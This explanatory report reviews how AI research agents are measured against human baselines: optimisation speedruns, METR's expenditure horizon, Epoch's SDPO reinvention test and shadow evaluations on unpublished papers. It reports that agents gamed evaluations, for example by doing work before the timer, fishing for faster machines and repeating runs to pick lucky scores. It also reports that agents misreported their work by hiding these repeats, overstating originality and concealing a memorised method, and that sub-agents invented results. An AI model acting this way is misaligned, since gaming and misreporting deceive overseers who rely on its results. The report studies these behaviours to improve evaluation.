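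The August runs that started from human ideas come closest to testing a mixed group, and they showed no benefit. But the people in those runs had no further say after contributing one written proposal, so they couldn't stop an unpromising line of work, question a suspicious score or notice that five agents were trying the same thing. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the arrangement they recommend, in which people take over the agents' best methods and improve them.

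## Records in public optimisation contests

Public contests attract more free human work than evaluators can usually pay for. RE-Bench's human attempts totalled 568 hours across seven tasks. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours into one contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, by April 2026.

In a public optimisation contest, anyone can submit a program that beats the current record under fixed rules. Contestants are all trying to beat the same number, unlike many researchers who publish papers. Every record comes with a date and its code. The dates let evaluators start an agent from a version newer than its training data, and the gaps between records give some idea of how hard the next improvement will be. METR (2026) suggests starting agents at a chosen point in the history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from there.

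### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. A loss of 3.28 means p is typically e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Contestants can change almost everything except the data, the hardware and the target, and the fastest training time wins.

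| Date | Record | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, a reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Community contributors |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Community contributors |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | Record 78, where METR later started its agents |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | Three students at Yale |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | An AI system from the company Recursive |
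| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds, then 6.7 | The last step by Herman Brunborg |

Progress has been uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025. The Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before they cut the time by 0.6 seconds (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). The June record cut the time by 3% (Wang, 2026). Brunborg then cut it by 83% in one step by giving the model hints that his program looks up from short sequences of text (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026).

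Loss and training time both vary from run to run, so a contestant could set a false record by luck. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, require an average loss of 3.28 or less, with less than a 1% probability that the result is due to chance. Because machines differ in speed, contestants also run the record-holding program and their own on the same machine, and the maintainer subtracts the time saved from the official record. In one case, the old program had an official time of 86.10 seconds but took 86.74 on the contestant's machine. The new program took 86.22 there, so the record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58.

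A contest with a long history can include records that were easy to set. METR classified the first 77 records, from 36 contributors, with the help of an AI model. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Most of the first 20 records just brought the program up to date with existing research, so they are a much weaker human baseline than the later ones.

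One early exception was Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights, which developers have since used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. METR found nothing comparable in the four records that the contest credited to AI agents by April 2026. One of these agents, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. But four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR thought the agents' records looked much like recent human contributions.

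### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR used the contest to measure agents' expenditure horizons. This takes two curves. One gives the agent's percentage gain, a(x), after x dollars of spending on the model and GPUs. The other gives the human gain, which METR treats as a straight line:

h(x) = x / 2,500

The horizon is the budget x at which the agent's gain, a(x), equals the human gain, h(x). Suppose an agent gains 1% with its first $1,000 and nothing afterwards, while people need $2,500 to gain 1%. The horizon is then $2,500. With $5,000, people would have gained 2% and the agent would still have 1%. Similarly, agents in RE-Bench made fast early gains, but people later overtook them.

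The figure of $2,500 comes from two rough estimates. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total, which works out to about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records with known hours. Correcting for this gave 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

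METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. The correction factor of 1.58 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which alone would put the cost of a 1% gain between about $1,600 and $3,900. The estimate also omits about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. METR counted an average of 24 hours for each of the six records, so including this work could double the cost.

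METR then started six models from record 78. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 GPUs for its experiments. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files they couldn't edit, and checked that the model to be trained was still untrained when the timer started.

All six agents appeared to make progress. When METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and $2,300. These gains equal one or two typical human contributions.

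The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents and judged about 70% of the ideas fit to merge into the shared program. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He would have rejected a change that froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because it was tuned too closely to that target. If only mergeable gains count, Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 0.9%, and its horizon is at most about $2,250.

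The horizon is very sensitive to the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price for human work from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times as long and puts it ahead of GPT-5.5. The agents' gains of 1.5% and 1% don't depend on that price, so they are more robust results than the horizons. The agents were also expensive. A 1.5% gain would cost about $3,750 at METR's price for human work, compared with a budget of up to $10,000 for the agent. GPU time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would waste less of it. The human contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs across all their records, so METR left that cost out of the human line.

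### What the crossing point assumes

The curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. METR explains this by comparing an agent to a short apple picker who quickly collects the low apples but can't reach the rest, so paying for a second copy doesn't double the harvest. A starting program that other agents have already improved has fewer easy improvements left, which shortens the horizon. Record 78 already included some AI contributions.

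If future agents can keep improving results as cheaply as people at every budget, the curves will never cross and the horizon will be undefined. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions. Evaluators could then measure agents as they now measure people, by the cost of each further 1% improvement.

The straight line for human progress is also an assumption, and Brunborg's October record fits it badly. No single record from number 19 to number 82 had improved the time by more than 8%. Going from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 takes about 178 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's price per cut, that would cost about $440,000, more than the $250,000 METR estimated for all human work on the contest up to April. METR had warned that its method suits problems with steady progress, and progress in the contest had looked steady for over a year.

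If large jumps like this are a normal, though rare, result of human effort, METR's line undervalues that effort and its horizons are too long. The jump also weakens the case for using contest records as a human baseline. Hundreds of hours of competition had gone into the program METR chose, yet seven months later someone could train to the same target in less than a tenth of the time. The agent that gained 1.5% and the people before it were all far from the limit of what was possible.

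An agent's result can also reflect later records in its training data. In earlier METR runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and used one that a person had added later. METR therefore moved the starting point to March 2026, after the training cut-off of every model except Opus 4.8, whose data runs to May. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could describe any, including Opus 4.8. The remaining risk is that a developer trained its model on the contest itself. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they did.

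*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, turned 19 of the records into tasks in which agents had to reproduce the next improvement. The older agents it tested struggled to do so even when given hints about the improvement.

### Prime Intellect's runs

A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's weights), its settings and the initial weights, but not the model's design. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, describes two agents that worked on this track for about two weeks in the spring. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

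The 60-step win came from a large search that combined and tuned other people's methods. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours and could read the contestants' latest code, and Opus built its winning program around a method that a human contestant had just posted. When the rules required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

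In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* repeated the test without internet access, in 153 runs with 18 models. Agents started from a tuned baseline listed by the contest at 3,250 steps. A contestant had earlier cut the baseline from 3,325 steps just by choosing better settings. In a note reposted on Backlist, the contestant warned that "weak baselines can make any idea look promising".

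To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with random seeds it couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, a threshold the program would meet by luck alone only about once in a thousand attempts. Under this stricter rule, the baseline needed 3,290 steps, so Prime Intellect measured progress from there towards the best human claim of 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time | Gap closed |
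|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent scaffold) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code scaffold) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 27% |
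| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,170 | 3,110 | 1.9 | 26% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,225 | 3,120 | 1.9 | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 3,150 | 1.8 | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,214 | 3,214 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 3,220 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 3,230 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
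| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 7% |

No agent got down to 2,600 steps, though Fable's 2,726 would have easily beaten the record from May. The five lowest-ranked models started from the better settings but cut 50 to 70 steps, fewer than the 75 that the contestant had cut by retuning the old baseline.

Small differences in the table mean little. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, so Fable's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, which favours lucky runs. The final results also come from runs of very different lengths. But Fable and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect matched the best runs by time, number of experiments or amount of text generated.

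The percentages also depend on the reference points. The stricter rule moved the baseline by 40 steps, but the 2,600-step figure is an unmerged claim under the contest's own rule. If the stricter rule also moved that figure by 40 steps, to 2,640, Fable would have closed 87% of the gap.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Most models came up with the same ideas, and the best models tested them more carefully. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run or blamed it for a failure caused by a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the program. Fable also tried pairs of changes that each made training worse on their own. One late retest saved 31 steps.

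The agents had no internet access, so they could not copy the newest records, but they may have seen earlier ones in training. Opus 4.8's training data extends into May 2026, when contestants were posting new methods for this track. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the models' different cut-off dates gave them access to different papers.

A score of 82% also doesn't carry over to other versions of the contest. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, in which agents without internet access had about 2.7 days on eight GPUs. They recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

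### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

The image-classifier speedrun mentioned earlier uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last record set by a person for reaching 94% accuracy on one A100 GPU was 2.59 seconds. An AI system from the company Hiverge then reduced it to 1.98 seconds, so later agents that start from the record are no longer competing with a human result.

In July 2026, the research group Fulcrum gave Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, without internet access. Fable cut Hiverge's time by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. People had long used this technique in contests with larger images, but it was new to this one. The other two models couldn't improve on Hiverge's program.

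Fable's gain initially looked much larger, at 22%. Some of its programs did part of the work before the timer started. It also resubmitted repeatedly to try to get a faster machine, and left the GPU idle for a minute to cool down before a timed run. Fulcrum removed these tricks and ran the remaining program 200 times to get the final figure. In August, METR noted that the contest had not acknowledged the result as a record.

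Fulcrum also tried Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the older human program, which they improved by about 23%. Most of that gain came from undoing a change by the testers, who had lengthened the training so that the program would reliably reach 94%. Both models had memorised the whole human program, and Fable had memorised Hiverge's. Because each model started from the program it had memorised, it could not improve its score by recalling that program.

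### Have records started to fall faster?

Individual announcements suggest that agents can improve almost anything with a measurable score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has language models rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, sped up an important calculation in training the company's Gemini models by 23%. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that their system TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a problem, improved on the best known result for all five problems they tried. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent, autoresearch, work for two days on his program for training a small chatbot. The agent cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

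If such gains were common and cheap, long-running records should have begun to fall faster. METR checked for this speed-up in August 2026 by plotting the history of seven optimisation problems.

| Problem | Progress up to August 2026 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular gains since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | 2.59 to 1.98 seconds in the latest step | The latest record |
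| Hutter Prize, compressing 1 GB of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi, commercial optimisation software | Yearly speedups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Most improvements in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One small speed patch |
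| Theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices | Exponent down by 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

None of the seven showed a clear change of slope. METR found this puzzling, especially since reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply over the same period. Reports for the data-transfer program cURL, for example, went from nine in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026.

Several of these series could hardly have shown a change. METR was looking for a break in the trend around January 2026, but Gurobi's data ends in 2025. Records for the Hutter Prize and the matrix multiplication exponent improve so rarely that a few months without progress are normal. People had most visibly tried agents on the two speedruns, where METR called any acceleration unclear.

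The NanoGPT record halved between June and October, and Brunborg then cut it to a sixth. Progress has clearly sped up, but this is not clear evidence about agents, because Brunborg presents his record as his own work. A record in a person's name may still involve AI, and METR had already suggested unattributed AI use as a possible reason for the faster progress in late 2025 and early 2026.

A large gain on one component can also be small for the whole system. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one calculation shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the calculation took up about 5% of the training time. Karpathy's 11% gain was for a whole program, but people hadn't spent years competing to improve that program. METR adds that AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, in which case public records would understate the acceleration.

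Announcements of records give a biased picture because developers have little reason to publish failures. For the four early AI records in the NanoGPT contest, METR couldn't find out how many attempts had failed, how much computing they had used or how closely people had directed the agents. Karpathy's account is more useful because he reported that autoresearch tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. TTT-Discover succeeded on every problem its developers tried, but they had chosen the problems themselves.

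Researchers inside an AI company can overestimate an agent's contribution too. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made large contributions and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In a survey reported in the card, staff estimated that the model made them around four times as productive. Four of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. These answers are impressions, and Anthropic advised caution in interpreting the productivity estimate.

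## Tests on human work the agents had not seen

A contest record becomes public as soon as someone sets it, and new models may learn it in training within months. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing agents with human work that is newer than the models' training data or not yet published. The agent then has to do the research itself, because it can't remember or look up the human results.

### Reinventing a training method

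Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval around a machine-learning technique that people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results, from October.

The technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of reinforcement learning introduced in January 2026. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem and usually learns only from whether it succeeded. If a long program fails, that result doesn't show which part to change, but the computer often returns an error message too. SDPO shows the model its own attempt together with the message and records how this changes the probability the model gives to each word fragment. It then trains the model to make the improved choices without the message.

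Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each, a little over a quarter of what Hugging Face's agent had for choosing training data. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide when to stop. The human baseline was SDPO. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch blocked internet access. On a scale where the existing method scores 0 and SDPO scores 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.15.

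Sol gets 35% on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye get 15% by comparing scores after similar training times and leaving out what Sol gained from repeating runs. Comparing at equal time is reasonable, but the source of the gain matters more. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it already knew, so even the 35% is little evidence of invention.

Owen and Bye judged that Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. This result may understate the model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and the limit could have affected Epoch's test too. But Fable 5 came first among the 18 models in Prime Intellect's speedrun test, so it evidently kept a good deal of research skill.

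SDPO is also a demanding target because Epoch chose it after it had succeeded. Many researchers use 3,000 GPU-hours on a new training method and have nothing to publish. Two strong models couldn't match one good human idea in this test, but it can't show how they compare with a typical researcher. To measure that, Epoch would have to give several human teams the same code and GPU-hours, and count the failures as well.

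### Write-ups that oversold the result

Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. The transcripts show that both knew a lucky repeat would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

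The agents also overstated their originality. They explained their methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The distinction hardly matters to a laboratory that wants to save researchers' time, because someone has to check every result either way.

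Many metric-learning researchers also reported their luckiest scores, but readers of their papers could at least suspect this from the missing validation data. Epoch's staff had to go through the agents' runs to find out which gains were real.

### Models that already knew the answer

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out while Epoch was finishing its study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by adapting a partial copy of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but presented the method without mentioning the name.

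Astra's score therefore can't be ranked with Sol's, because Sol had to invent a method and Astra only had to rebuild one. A chart of all four models would seem to show rapid progress in invention, but much of the rise could come from memory.

Neither of the newer models fully solved the task, even with a large head start. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the published result. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the low scores. Either the agents also had trouble getting a known idea to work, or SDPO's published score is unusually hard to reproduce. An experienced engineer could help separate these explanations by trying to rebuild SDPO from the paper with the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

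### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues took the questions for their shadow evaluations from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions:

- The Personas question is about the character of language models. Training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and researchers can treat the difference between the new and old weights as a direction. The agent had to find out whether such directions can be used to measure, combine and control a model's traits.
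- The TabPFN question is about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data stop resembling the old. The agent had to design an alarm that reacts to harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, and that works because of something special about these models.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution, helped set the budgets, and graded the finished papers on a conference review form.

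Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and full web access. Each could also delegate work to sub-agents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished PDF. The agents originally had five days. They handed in drafts that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The team also worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked both agents to make their papers more readable.

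The Personas agent chose five traits, such as cheerful and formal, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Text used to train a model to be cheerful is full of cheerful words, so the trained model would probably use more of them whether or not anything deeper had changed. David Africa, one of the human authors, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". The agent did make one very good decision, which was to give a rival method the same training budget as its own. The result overturned the agent's main claim.

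The TabPFN agent reached two negative findings. The first was that an alarm can't detect a change in the correct answers if the rest of the data stay the same. This is true simply because the alarm never sees the correct answers. The second was that signals from inside the model are no better than ordinary methods at detecting changes in the data. The agent based this on a handful of signals that had failed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

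The agent also proposed a simple alarm based on the model's predictions, which beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The agent had also written its own version of one of the published methods, although the original code is public. If that version was poor, one of the two comparisons was against a weak baseline, a problem auditors also found in many human papers.

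| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (Reject) | 1 of 6 (Strong Reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Neither paper was close to acceptance. Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve of the study's coauthors was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU machines and got past every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug.

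### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures:

- Poor judgement about what a good paper needs. The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- Unimaginative responses to criticism. When the AI reviewers found a flaw, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
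- Failure to start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and never fundamentally changed direction.
- Bad use of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Forgotten instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review that came with its budget.

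These categories overlap, and the study's coauthors disagree about the causes, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others a failure of reasoning. The agents did report their results honestly. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Epoch's agents behaved very differently, and the task may explain why. Epoch set a number to beat, and agents could raise their score by repeating runs, while a lucky run did little for the agents in the shadow evaluations. The two studies also used different models, which may have contributed.

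More reasoning helped somewhat. In two pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 wrote such poor papers that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the authors. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake the agents had made in their research.

To check whether OpenClaw was limiting the agents' performance, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the money by the time it began testing its chosen solution on a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It again reported a negative finding and made no new contribution, although it found a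 dataset with a real change in it. The repeat makes it unlikely that one model or scaffold was to blame, but it is only one more run on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues have announced runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so a current agent might well write a better paper. That paper might still not be good, since Astra failed most of the follow-up projects that Lee and colleagues set.

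### The authors as graders

The authors knew things an ordinary reviewer could easily have missed. Nguyen recognised the TabPFN agent's alarm as either an exact copy of one earlier method or a part of another. He also knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tried don't help. He could therefore accept its individual results and still reject its sweeping conclusion.

There are also signs that Africa was attached to his own approach. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. Still, he gave the agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality, which he would have been unlikely to do if he disliked every approach but his own.

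The graders weren't independent of the study either, since they are among its coauthors. One author of the TabPFN paper belongs to the core team that ran the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A reader who expects that it will could fairly ask for other graders. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, along with the agent's paper for the Personas task, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

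Bias could have lowered the agents' scores by a point, but it probably didn't make good papers look bad. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review for exceeding the page limit. The reviewing sub-agent, which had no method of its own to defend, made many of the same criticisms. It called the Personas traits "hand-picked" and pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing works. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

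The sub-agent's verdicts would be more convincing if it had also reviewed a good paper. It may reject everything, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. Other AI reviewers were more lenient. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Evaluators could test all these tools cheaply by running them on the two human papers.

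A bigger problem is that no people worked under the agents' conditions. The human authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, and nobody gave another qualified team the same question and six days. Such a team's paper might have been rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a lack of time didn't hold the agents back, because the agents left much of their budget unspent and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This convincingly explains the agents' failure, but it doesn't show what people would have achieved under the same conditions.

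A human control group would also help with the bias. Reviewers could grade a six-day human paper and a six-day agent paper on the same question without knowing which was which. They would still notice when an approach differed from their own, but they would have no reason to hold it against the AI in particular.

### Acceptance as the human baseline

In blind peer review, the human baseline is the standard human authors must meet to get a paper accepted. Developers have tested at least two systems this way, both described by Kirgis and colleagues.

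Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 planned and ran experiments and wrote three papers about them. One scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. The number of submissions is public, so readers can calculate a success rate of one in three, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Workshops also usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference.

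The company Intology reports that its system Zochi met a higher standard, with a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The paper is about getting chatbots to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers. This help may have been mostly editorial, but a good reply to reviewers can change a decision, so the acceptance wasn't the system's work alone. Readers also can't work out a success rate from one acceptance unless Intology says how many papers it submitted.

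Luck plays a large part in such decisions. In the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS mentioned earlier, which took place in 2014 and 2021, about half of the variation in scores reflected the reviewers' subjective opinions. The committees' rate of disagreement fits an acceptance rate of about 25%, which for 200 papers would look like this:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
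|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 25 | 25 |
| First committee rejects | 25 | 125 |

A paper that the first committee rejects therefore has a 25 in 150 chance, or one in six, of being accepted by the second. If a developer submitted three different papers with that chance, at least one would be accepted 42% of the time, and with ten papers, 84% of the time. AI-written papers may have worse odds than the average rejected human paper, but they are cheap to produce, so a developer can compensate by submitting more.

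The same noise means that a single rejection proves little, since conferences also turn down many good papers. Peer review has one advantage over the shadow evaluations, which is that reviewers grade human and AI papers side by side without knowing which are which. Developers could make much better use of peer review by announcing every submission in advance and reporting every decision.

### An employer's standard

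Epoch AI has also compared agents with the standard it sets for its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks based on work at Epoch, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. In a February trial, an Epoch researcher had tried to hand parts of his job to AI, but it failed every task.

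By October the models were doing much better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. It is hard to draw conclusions about jobs from an average like this, because a model could get about 65% by doing seven of the 11 tasks perfectly and failing the other four, or by leaving a third of every task undone. The first model could take over a lot of work, but the second might save very little because someone would have to find and fix the gaps each time.

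A pass mark avoids this ambiguity. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks in November. None met the standard of Epoch's staff, not even the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

This test is harder than beating a published score in one respect, because an employee's work has to be usable as a whole. But employees don't always meet their employer's standard. Grading some of the staff's own work the same way, with names removed, would show how often they do. Epoch's tasks also reflect the needs of one research group, and a laboratory that trains large models would choose different ones.

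### How long a task stays unseen

Unpublished tasks don't stay unseen for long. The Personas paper came out in July, soon after the agents' runs, so any agent with web access can now read it and later models may be trained on it. SDPO was also usable as an unseen test only briefly. The paper appeared in January, and by October Epoch already had two models with knowledge of it.

Using unpublished work also makes the results harder to check. The TabPFN paper wasn't public when the study came out, so Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's paper and its detailed logs. Outsiders can therefore examine the Personas task but not the TabPFN task, although of the two, only the TabPFN task was still a clean test.

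Grading is also slow, because the authors need days to review an agent's paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, reports over a hundred hours spent on the agents' logs. At the same rate, 20 papers would take more than 1,000 hours.

Twenty papers still wouldn't give a precise answer. If an agent succeeded on six, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 12% to 54%. With two papers, an agent with a 50% success rate would have a 25% chance of failing on both. The shadow evaluations are stronger evidence than that figure suggests, because the papers failed badly and for similar reasons. But both questions called for original empirical research, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on more incremental projects.

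Published papers are easier to find than unpublished ones. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which agents worked on published research in the natural sciences and experts other than the original authors graded the results. Using outside graders avoids the original authors' attachment to their own approach, but using published work brings back the risk that the agent has already seen the answer.

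Evaluators can get more comparisons from each unpublished paper by running several models on its research question before it appears. Conference review takes months, which leaves time for old and new models, and perhaps a second human team, to attempt the same question. The paper's authors could then grade all the attempts together without knowing who made them.
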